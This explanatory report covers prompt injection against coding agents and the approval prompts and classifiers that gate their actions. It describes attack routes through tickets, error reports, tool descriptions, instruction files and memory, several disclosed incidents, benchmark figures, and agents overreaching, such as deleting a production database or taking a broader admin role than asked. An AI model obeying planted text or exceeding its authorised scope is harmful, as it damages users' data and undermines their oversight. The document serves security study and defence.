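An outsider who wants to delete the online shop's orders would normally have to steal a password or break into a server. If the shop's coding agent reads support tickets and can write to the order database, filing a ticket that contains instructions may be enough, even without an account at the shop. The ticket's text enters the model's context, and if the model follows the instructions, the harness carries them out with the shop's credentials. This is prompt injection, and it makes the agent a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it.

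### Why a model follows instructions it finds

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types a database command into a web form and a poorly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text only as text. Language models have no such separation. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that the user's request and everything the agent has read reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and that models can't reliably judge an instruction by where it came from.

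Developers can label the parts of the context and train a model to give the user's words more weight than text from a web page. Both measures make attacks fail more often. But the model reads the labels as tokens, like the rest of the context, and according to Anthropic, all such measures influence what an agent tends to do without limiting what it can do.

A model can't ignore every instruction in the material it reads, because its task often requires following some of them. When a programmer tells an agent to fix the bug in a ticket, the agent has to learn from the ticket what needs fixing. An honest request to remove duplicate orders may look the same as a malicious request to remove real ones. To tell them apart, the agent would have to know who wrote the ticket and what that person was entitled to ask for, and it may not be able to learn either from the text alone.

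### Text in tickets, pages and repositories

When companies ask how to secure their MCP connections, Anthropic answers that an audited connector "isn't the same as audited data". A team can read a server's code, pin its version and scan it for malware, but the server will still deliver whatever strangers have written in the service it connects to. For example, a GitHub connector that passes every check can load planted instructions into the model's context from a repository's README, its introductory file.

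Anthropic recommends inspecting tool results before the model reads them, even though this takes time and misses some attacks. Investigators may find no sign of a successful attack afterwards, because the log shows only an authorised call.

Planted text can pass through several systems before it reaches an agent. In August 2025, Willison (2025) described a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs that involved Jira and the customer support service Zendesk. Many companies automatically turn support emails into Jira tickets, so text from a stranger's email could reach Cursor through MCP as part of an internal ticket.

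Singh, Yang and Chen of Concordia University tested how coding agents handle malicious GitHub issues. Their benchmark, *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), contains 696 variants of six original issues from two real open-source projects. *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* (2026), a summary of the study, reports 4,176 runs with Cursor, Claude Code and the desktop version of Codex. In 66.5 per cent of them, the malicious issue got past every safeguard. Codex did worst, at 79.2 per cent. None of the refusals came from defences in the harness, so the models must have made them all.

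Another study from the same month seems to contradict this. *Agent Data Injection* (2026), a summary of research by Choi and colleagues, reports that planted instructions succeed only 0.0 to 0.7 per cent of the time against modern agents. The difference probably has a lot to do with where the malicious text was. In the Concordia tests, the agent's task was to deal with the issue, so the attacker was in effect writing the task. Many defences look for text that diverts an agent from what its user asked for, and the malicious text in these tests didn't do that.

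Choi and colleagues warn about a different attack, which plants false data instead of instructions. An attacker might file a fake ticket at the shop claiming that the 340 accounts with no postcode are left over from a test. A filter that looks for commands would miss the ticket because it contains none, but an agent assigned to clean up test data might delete real customers' accounts.

### Tools that mislead or change

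Putting malicious instructions in a tool's description is called tool poisoning. It can work even if the agent never calls the tool, because the description is already in the model's context.

In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI applications against tool poisoning in November 2025. They connected each application to a malicious server on an isolated machine and made ordinary requests, such as adding two numbers. The four kinds of attack were designed to read private files, log the user's activity, create a phishing link and run outside code.

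| Application | Prevented | Partly succeeded | Fully succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Desktop | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Langflow | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | 0 | 0 | 4 |

All seven have changed a great deal since then, so the table doesn't reliably show which is safest now. Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, but their evidence for this is limited. Cursor ran with its default selection of models, while Claude Code and several others used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some attacks failed simply because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to carry them out, so Cursor's results may reflect its models as well as the application itself.

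Five of the seven applications passed tool descriptions to the model without checking them, which may be the study's more lasting finding. Users rarely see the full descriptions while they work. Huang and colleagues recommend scanning each description when a server registers its tools, and requiring a new registration for any change.

A team usually approves a server once, so later changes matter. With a local server, the team can read the code and keep the same version. A company that runs a remote server can alter its tools at any time, so the team's agents may now be using tools quite different from the ones it approved. Anthropic keeps reviewing the connectors in its own directory. It advises companies to treat any others as untrusted and to test them first on fake data, where a malicious tool can do little damage.

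Pinning a plugin to a reviewed version only helps if the software checks that it received that version. In September 2026 the security company AIR Security disclosed a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI installed plugins. Plugin marketplaces pin each plugin to a reviewed version, but *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that the agents never made this check. An attacker could therefore run code on a user's machine without the user clicking anything. The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* reports that researchers warned such flaws pose an immediate risk to businesses.

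A server can also be dangerous even if its developer is honest. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools, and their program reported 27,123 possible security flaws. In 8,422 of these, the danger came from using several tools in sequence. For example, a tool may check its own input carefully but trust a file that another tool created, so together they allow something neither would allow alone.

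Zha and colleagues tried to reproduce 150 of the reported flaws by hand and succeeded with 124, including 19 of the 20 that involved several tools. When they ran only the last tool in each of those 19 sequences, the harmful effect never occurred. So a team can't establish that a server is safe by approving its tools one at a time. The scan doesn't show what share of servers an attacker could exploit in practice, since most of the reports remain unconfirmed and a server can have many flaws.

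### Settings, memory and pasted prompts

Coding agents also read files that people don't usually think of as messages, such as a repository's settings. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running an attacker's code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a programmer downloaded a repository to review a change, and the repository's settings made Claude Code run a command when it started. Claude Code had read those settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic has since fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer.

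The trust prompt doesn't help much if the user accepts it without knowing what is in the folder. Many agents read a file named AGENTS.md for standing instructions, much as Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a planted AGENTS.md file that the security company Forever Security found in a customer's downloads folder in October 2026. The file contained instructions to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran but couldn't find out how the file got there. In the company's tests, similar files hijacked both Codex and Claude Code. David recommends never starting an agent in a downloads folder and treating instruction files with the same caution as code.

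If an agent can write to its own memory, a single successful injection can last for months. Anthropic warns that text planted in a memory file, a CLAUDE.md file or the saved notes of a scheduled task loads again each time the agent starts. If the injection arrived in a ticket, deleting the ticket doesn't remove the saved text. Anthropic expects that checking this material at the start of a session will have to become more common.

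Subagents can reduce the risk of prompt injection or increase it. A subagent that reads an untrusted page and returns only a few facts keeps the page's text away from the main agent. But if the main agent trusts a subagent's report more than it would trust the page, an attacker who misleads the subagent gains more influence over the main agent.

Sometimes the planted text comes from the user. In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, a pasted prompt worked in 24 of 25 repeat runs. Defences that compare an agent's actions with its user's request help little here because the user did make the request. Anthropic says a human contractor would have done the same, and that only limits on which files and outside addresses the agent can reach would reliably have stopped the attack.

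### Sentry and Cline

Researchers at Tenet Security showed in June 2026 that outsiders could plant instructions in Sentry, the error-tracking service that the shop's agent used to investigate the checkout fault. Sentry has to accept error reports from visitors' browsers, so some of the data it stores comes from strangers. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports that agents connected to Sentry over MCP could not distinguish planted text from the service's own advice on fixing errors. The agents ran the attacker's code with the developer's full permissions.

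Tenet confirmed the problem on more than 100 real targets and had an 85 per cent success rate with popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The attack worked even when the agents had instructions to ignore untrusted data. Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations whose Sentry projects would accept planted reports, though not all were necessarily at risk, because the attack only works if an agent reads the error log. Tenet sells security for AI agents and so has an interest in reporting large numbers, but the attack route is plausible.

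Most of what is known about Sentry's reply comes from Tenet. Forkast reports that Sentry acknowledged the findings on 3 June, the day it received them, but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible". It did add a filter for one piece of text. Sentry has a point, since a service that collects error reports from the public can't verify who wrote them, and other monitoring and ticketing services have the same problem. But the agents confused strangers' text with Sentry's own advice, and Sentry could at least distinguish the two more clearly.

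The second case involved Cline, an open-source coding agent that programmers install from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The project used an AI bot to sort issues filed on its repository. On 9 February 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan disclosed a series of weaknesses that could let an attacker obtain the project's release credentials by planting text in an issue that the bot would read. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that an unknown person exploited the same flaw eight days later to publish an unauthorised version of Cline.

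Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) states that the new version appeared at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February and differed from the previous one only by an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. About eight hours later, Cline published a corrected version, marked the bad one as deprecated and revoked the stolen token. Its code editor extensions were not affected.

As Cline emphasises, the release contained no malicious code, and the harm seems to have been small, but that was the intruder's choice. The same access would have allowed a release that stole every user's passwords. A bot that only sorts issues looks like one of the safest uses of an agent. None of the weaknesses was new on its own, according to Snyk, and the damage came from their combination. Cline also had eight days between Khan's publication and the unauthorised release, during which the token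 still worked.

### How often injection succeeds

Anthropic commissioned the most direct comparison of Claude Code and Codex. The testing company Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios involving planted text, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times on the versions available on 17 July 2026. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm outside the test, such as a leak of sensitive data, financial fraud or a stolen login. Anthropic published these results:

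| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| The latest Claude models, permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex's Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex's Full Access mode | 19.03% |

If the second row covers the same three Claude models, its 0.09 per cent is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models themselves therefore provided nearly all the protection, and the test can't show how much auto mode's classifier adds. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that succeeded without it.

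Zero successes in 720 attempts also doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. If the attempts were independent, a rate of 0.4 per cent would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. They weren't fully independent, because each scenario ran ten times. If each scenario counts as a single trial, the same is true of a rate of about 4 per cent.

Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the comparison, and nobody adapted them to the models under test. This may have favoured OpenAI, if attacks tuned to one Claude model work better on other Claude models, or Anthropic, if it had already trained its newer models to resist what worked on Opus 4.7. Both products also used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in each company's own version, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on browser tasks. OpenAI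 updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, which could change its figure.

Real attackers can adapt to the defences they face. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, summarises an October 2025 study by 14 researchers, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (attempts to make a model break its developer's rules). Most of these defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers kept adjusting their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. People in a competition with 500 entrants and a $20,000 prize fund defeated all 12.

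Auto mode soon faced an attack of this kind. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) reported on 27 August that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found one. Rehberger says it works 80 per cent of the time. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, which measured resistance only to a fixed set of attacks, but it is a good reason not to read the zero in the table as immunity.

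Other tests allow repeated attempts. The table combines Anthropic's own figures for Opus 4.7 with later results reported by the news site The Decoder and by Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm that reviewed the joint system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Gray Swan, a security company, runs two of the tests.

| Test | Model | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, agent red teaming | Opus 4.7 | 1 | About 0.1% |
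| Gray Swan, agent red teaming | Opus 4.7 | 100, adaptive | 5–6% |
| Gray Swan, indirect injection | Opus 4.8 | 15 | 5.5% |
| Gray Swan, indirect injection | Fable 5 | 15 | 2.8% |
| Gray Swan, indirect injection | Mythos 5 | 15 | 2.6% |
| Gray Swan, indirect injection | Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
| Coding, adaptive attacks | Opus 4.8 | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Coding, adaptive attacks | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

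Rates are only comparable within the same test, where newer models usually do better than older ones. In its system card, Anthropic places Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on coding safety, which implies that the preview resisted these attacks better than Mythos 5.

For Opus 4.7, going from one attempt to 100 raised the success rate at least fiftyfold. An attacker who can file tickets or send error reports for free can easily make 100 attempts, so the 100-attempt rate is more useful to the shop.

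How often attacks succeed also depends on the agent's task. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that all attacks on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment had failed. VentureBeat reports that when the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards, and the success rate reached 57.1 per cent by the 200th attempt even with safeguards. Results for browser tasks have since improved greatly. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

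These numbers are of little use for judging the risk that an agent will destroy data. In describing the Trajectory Labs test, Anthropic names leaks, fraud and phishing as harms, but not the destruction of data. A model that has learned to refuse requests for passwords may be less likely to refuse a request to clean up old records.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Even if no defence stops every planted instruction, a team can limit the harm from one that succeeds. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three parts of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. A team can prevent this kind of theft by removing any one of them.

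Willison and MCP's maintainers both warn that the protocol makes such combinations easy to create. GitHub's official server once provided all three by itself, since it could read public issues, open private repositories and create public pull requests. When researchers find such a flaw in a finished product, the vendor usually fixes it by blocking the route through which data could leave, but no vendor can do this for tools that users have combined themselves. Willison is also sceptical of products that advertise catching 95 per cent of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

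The trifecta doesn't cover deletion. Suppose the shop blocks its agent from sending anything outside the company. A planted ticket can no longer leak customers' addresses, but it can still lead the agent to delete their orders. That attack needs only untrusted text and write access, not private data or a way to send it out. Willison later acknowledged that the trifecta only covers theft, and welcomed a rule from Meta that goes further.

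Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) states that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in any one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" covers any lasting change, such as deleting an order or deploying code. The shop's agent has all three properties if it reads customers' tickets and can write to the live database. To follow the rule, the shop would have to remove one of them.

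| Property removed | What the agent can still do | What a planted ticket could do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Change live orders at the request of staff | Nothing, since the agent never reads it |
| B | Read tickets and work on an isolated test copy | Damage the test copy |
| C | Read tickets and live orders, and suggest a repair | Mislead the person who reads the suggestion |

Meta discusses an agent much like this one, an internal coder that can change some production systems. It recommends removing A by tracing who wrote each piece of data and keeping untrusted text out of the model's context. People would review any material that was wrongly excluded. This is hard for a team that wants its agent to repair faults, because the agent learns about faults from tickets and error logs, and both may contain text written by strangers.

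Removing B can also be harder than it seems. The test site shares photo storage with the live shop, so a planted instruction could make an agent there delete the live photos. But the site seems to lack access to production, and a team might well count the agent as having only A and C.

Meta allows an agent to switch between combinations during a session if the switch goes only one way. Its example is an agent that searches the internet first and loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This is a sound defence against theft, but to prevent deletion the agent would also have to lose write access at that point, because the text it found online is still in its context. Memory creates a similar problem between sessions. An agent might read a poisoned page on Monday with no access to production, save a note about it, and start on Tuesday with write access and the note.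 Each session appears to satisfy the rule if the team forgets to count the agent's own notes as untrusted.

The rule also doesn't address mistakes, as Meta acknowledges. No account of the PocketOS loss mentions planted text. The agent had only two of the three properties, access to sensitive systems and the ability to change state, but it still deleted the production database.

Under Meta's rule, an agent whose task needs all three properties should not work autonomously and needs at least supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or by "another reliable means of validation". Meta admits that this suits background processes badly. For example, an agent that answers an alert at three in the morning by reading the error log and changing the live service has all three properties, but nobody is awake to supervise it.

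## Approval by people and by classifiers

Claude Code and Cursor offer versions of both kinds of supervision that Meta's rule allows. The harness can show the user an approval prompt before a tool call runs or leave the decision to an action classifier. In 2026 both companies made the classifier the default for new users, so people now make far fewer of these decisions.

### What an approval has to cover

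An approval amounts to consent only if the person knows what the action will do, approves that particular action and accepts its full effect, including any change to other people's work. Approving a general goal isn't enough, nor is having approved a similar action an hour earlier.

In a case from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of changes to the code. The agent issued a command to delete branches from the team's shared server if their names matched a pattern. The request did not amount to approval of that command, because the user had not seen the list of branches or named any particular one. Nothing in the request suggested that the user had considered colleagues, who might have had unfinished work there.

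If the harness had shown the user that command and the user had clicked "allow", the approval would have been specific, but the user still couldn't have told from a name pattern which branches would be deleted. A better prompt would list, say, 14 branches on the shared server, with the last person to change each, and mark the three that contain work found nowhere else. A user who reads that and agrees has consented to the deletion, although colleagues may still have grounds to complain.

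Most prompts show much less. The typical prompt in commercial products is a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports and finds that uninformative prompts contributed to 31. The request that deleted PocketOS's database identified the volume only by a string of characters, so showing the request in a prompt might not have helped much.

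Even a short, familiar command can be impossible to judge from its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. Each project's settings define what the command clears, so it may delete only files that the computer can regenerate in one project but delete the source code and its history in another.

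Their remedy, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and gives a second model a report of what changed. If that model blocks the command, Caper restores the copy to its earlier state. On a benchmark of 682 tasks, 6.7 per cent ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8 per cent for each of the six existing systems. But Caper can't reverse anything outside the copy, so it cuts off the network while the command runs. As a result, it could not try out a command that deletes branches on a shared server.

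### How people answer prompts

Users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's prompts in Anthropic's early 2026 figures and 97 per cent in the figures it published in August. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because the prompts would be working perfectly if 97 of every 100 commands were harmless and users stopped the other three.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 per cent of individual requests, and takes this as a sign that people approve requests without reading them closely. People probably do read plans more closely, since a plan describes the work in ordinary language. But users also reject plans to ask for changes, so many of those rejections may have nothing to do with safety.

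How often people avoid the prompts altogether is better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active terminal users had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost any command. Someone who writes such a rule approves actions before the agent has proposed them, and so hasn't consented to any particular one.

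*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approval as a request to automate the same decision in future, because the approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than what the user wants.

Permission rules written in advance did badly in a controlled study. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group approved every action individually, another relied on an automated reviewer, and the third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

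The group with rules blocked about 40 per cent of the overreaching actions. The figures imply that people asked to approve each action blocked roughly 60 per cent, and the automated reviewer 54 per cent. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the action came up. They then tended to approve it, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

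### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code has six permission modes, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | The user decides |
| Accept edits | Reading, edits and common file commands in the project | The user decides |
| Plan | Reading, and exploratory commands the classifier allows | No edits until the user approves a plan |
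| Auto | Whatever the rules and the classifier allow | The classifier blocks it, with a few exceptions |
| Don't ask | Only tools approved in advance | The harness refuses it |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | The harness asks about a few actions or refuses them |

Auto mode began as a research preview on the Team plan on 24 March 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) records its release to all users on 10 July. It became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August, and Anthropic has since extended that default. According to Anthropic's current documentation, new interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode on every plan, including Enterprise, and through every cloud provider. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an outside guide checked against the software on 12 November, confirms this.

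Manual mode is still the default for headless runs and for organisations with Anthropic's HIPAA configuration, named after the US medical privacy law. Users who had already chosen another mode keep it, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

In auto mode, the harness first checks each tool call against the permission rules, which can allow it, refuse it or require the user's approval. The harness ignores allow rules so broad that they would let almost any command skip the classifier. If no rule applies, it lets the agent read files and edit those in the project without further checks, since the user can review and reverse edits through version control. With a few exceptions, everything else goes to the classifier, including terminal commands and most calls to MCP tools.

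The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the standing instructions in CLAUDE.md. The harness removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because planted instructions usually arrive in them. The drawback is that if the agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

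To save time, the classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that passes most calls, though it is tuned to err on the side of blocking. Anything it flags goes to a slower stage in which the model reasons before deciding. If that stage also blocks the call, the agent gets a reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

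Anthropic's default rules block production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, and removal of lasting resources that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. In one internal case, an engineer asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked that choice because the role gave far more access than the engineer had asked for.

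The user can clear many of these blocks by approving the action in conversation. Anthropic's rules for this approval come close to a proper standard of consent. According to the documentation, the user must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a command would overwrite. By default, an approval covers one action.

Teams should still read the defaults closely, because they change. In early 2026, Anthropic's list of blocked actions included pushing code directly to the main branch. According to its documentation, Anthropic now allows pushes to any branch of the working repository, including main, though it still checks what they contain. At the online shop, a push to main would change the live site unless the team has protected the branch.

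### Cursor's Auto-review

Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a similar system, Auto-review, which has been the recommended default since 29 May 2026. A call on the user's allowlist runs immediately. Other terminal commands run in a sandbox if they can work within its limits on file and network access. Cursor sends the remaining calls to a classifier. Auto-review applies only to agents on the user's own computer, since Cursor's cloud agents run on separate machines and never ask for approval.

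Cursor's classifier can open files before it decides. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that whether a command to run a script is safe can depend on the script's contents. Reading the script gives Cursor's classifier a better chance of judging the command's full effect than Anthropic's has from the command alone. But it also exposes the classifier to text that somebody else may have written, which Anthropic's design tries to avoid.

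When the classifier blocks a call, the agent can try another approach, or it can decide that the action makes sense anyway, and Cursor then asks the user. The classifier blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews, and about 7 per cent of conversations include at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak built a test set with 6,122 labelled examples from ordinary work, plus invented dangerous cases, but they don't report how many dangerous actions the classifier misses.

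Cursor's *Agent Security* calls the run modes "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". The July edition of *Run Modes* had a heading saying that Auto-review was not a security boundary. The November edition drops the heading but keeps the warning that the classifier can make mistakes in both directions. Users can also give the classifier instructions in plain English, such as a request to approve every command that touches a cloud account, but Cursor's *permissions.json reference* describes these as "steering, not enforcement".

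The classifier may also treat similar actions differently. In the forum post *Auto Review Run Mode is "buggy"*, a user says they asked to confirm any change in Jira, but sometimes one of five similar updates ran while the other four waited for approval. This is one person's report, but Gomes and McPeak acknowledge the general problem. They ran test cases repeatedly to find any that the classifier allowed six times and blocked four times.

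### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran, and recorded the tester's answer. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 (89 per cent).

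Anthropic adds that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other two numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If these testers had reviewed every command that auto mode allowed, they would have stopped six more, raising the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The two checks together would still have missed 110 commands. If the checks had failed independently, they would have missed about 100, so the testers were not especially good at catching what the classifier missed.

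Fatigue explains part of the testers' poor result. They blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. But most testers approved a clearly dangerous command even while they were fresh, so shorter sessions alone would not have fixed the problem.

Anthropic makes the product and had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own code, and a wrong answer could not destroy anything they cared about. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. An engineer guarding the shop's real orders would probably be more careful, though we can't tell from the study how much more. In Yan's study, people who approved each action stopped around 60 per cent of the overreach. They had only 18 actions to judge and saw a description of each. People's performance evidently depends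 heavily on what a prompt shows them and how many prompts they see.

The test also favoured the classifier in some ways. An obviously dangerous command should be easier to block than an overeager one that looks like a sensible next step. And Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands people and the classifier would each have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent.

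### How often classifiers err

Anthropic's tests from March 2026 cover both kinds of error. For overeager behaviour, Anthropic collected 52 actions from real sessions, each of which an employee had refused or somebody had flagged later, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed. The classifier missed nine of the 52 (17 per cent). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval).

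The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees. The quick first stage, used alone, would have blocked 8.5 per cent of those calls but missed only 6.6 per cent of the overeager actions. Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer interruptions. The tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the default classifier now runs on the newer Sonnet 5.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something else as permission. For example, it accepted a user's request to "clean up the PR" as approval for overwriting a branch's history. Anthropic calls this "approval-shaped evidence" and says it found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The conditions for consent are therefore hard for a model to apply, even when its instructions spell them out.

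In the invented calculation for the shop, a classifier that misses 17 per cent of destructive errors would reduce the expected number that get through from 0.5 to 0.085 a year. The chance of at least one in a year would fall from 39 to about 8 per cent, or to between 4 and 14 per cent given the uncertainty in the miss rate. If the classifier reviewed all 50,000 writes, it would also block about 200 legitimate ones, and the worst possible loss would still be £2 million.

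OpenAI reports comparable figures for its own reviewer in Codex, which is also named Auto-review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that it refused 90.3 per cent of overeager actions in a test. Those actions were synthetic, so the figure doesn't show that Codex's reviewer is better than Anthropic's. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and the reviewer checked the other 720. It refused seven, and only three of those refusals ended with a question to the user. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the system "should not be treated as a guarantee of security".

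Anthropic has also compared its modes using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions.

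This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. Users choose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, auto mode's percentage would fall even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British company that studies AI safety, to test the classifier against synthetic attacks inserted into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public. Across the attacks Apollo had shared and a set it had withheld, the share that the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On the withheld set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per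 cent of those the old one had caught. Anthropic cautions that the 7 per cent figure doesn't apply to ordinary use, where such attacks are rare.

### Limits that nobody stated

An independent test from November 2026 produced much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 operations tasks, including branch clean-ups. The three agents' permission checkers approved between 54 and 93 per cent of out-of-bounds actions.

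The benchmark is deliberately ambiguous, however. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit. For 132 of the 143 out-of-bounds actions, the forbidden part appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. No checker could have known the limit in those cases, although a cautious one could have blocked the action until the user clarified the request.

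Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete and in which environment. They put the same recorded actions to the checkers again:

| Checker | Out-of-bounds actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
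| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas a stricter checker would normally reduce one and increase the other. The agents improved too. When they repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-bounds action in 384 runs. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94 per cent of its tasks, up from 25 per cent.

Stronger checking models didn't achieve this. With Claude Opus 5.5 as Claude Code's checker, misses fell from ten of 24 to one. They fell only because the model refused to give a verdict on any of the cases that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With this checker, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

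These results are a best case, because Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the answer key. Real users forget things, and nobody tested incomplete or mistaken limits. The samples were also small, with only 24 out-of-bounds actions for Claude Code. Even so, in the branch clean-up, a user could type "Delete only my own branches, only on this laptop, and only if they are already merged" in a few seconds, which would remove most of the guesswork for both the agent and the classifier.

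### Approving changes to production

Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, although testers in one study approved 86 per cent of dangerous commands. Those testers were answering routine prompts, while the advice is about careful review. A team that follows the advice has to make sure its reviewers aren't answering routine prompts as the testers were.

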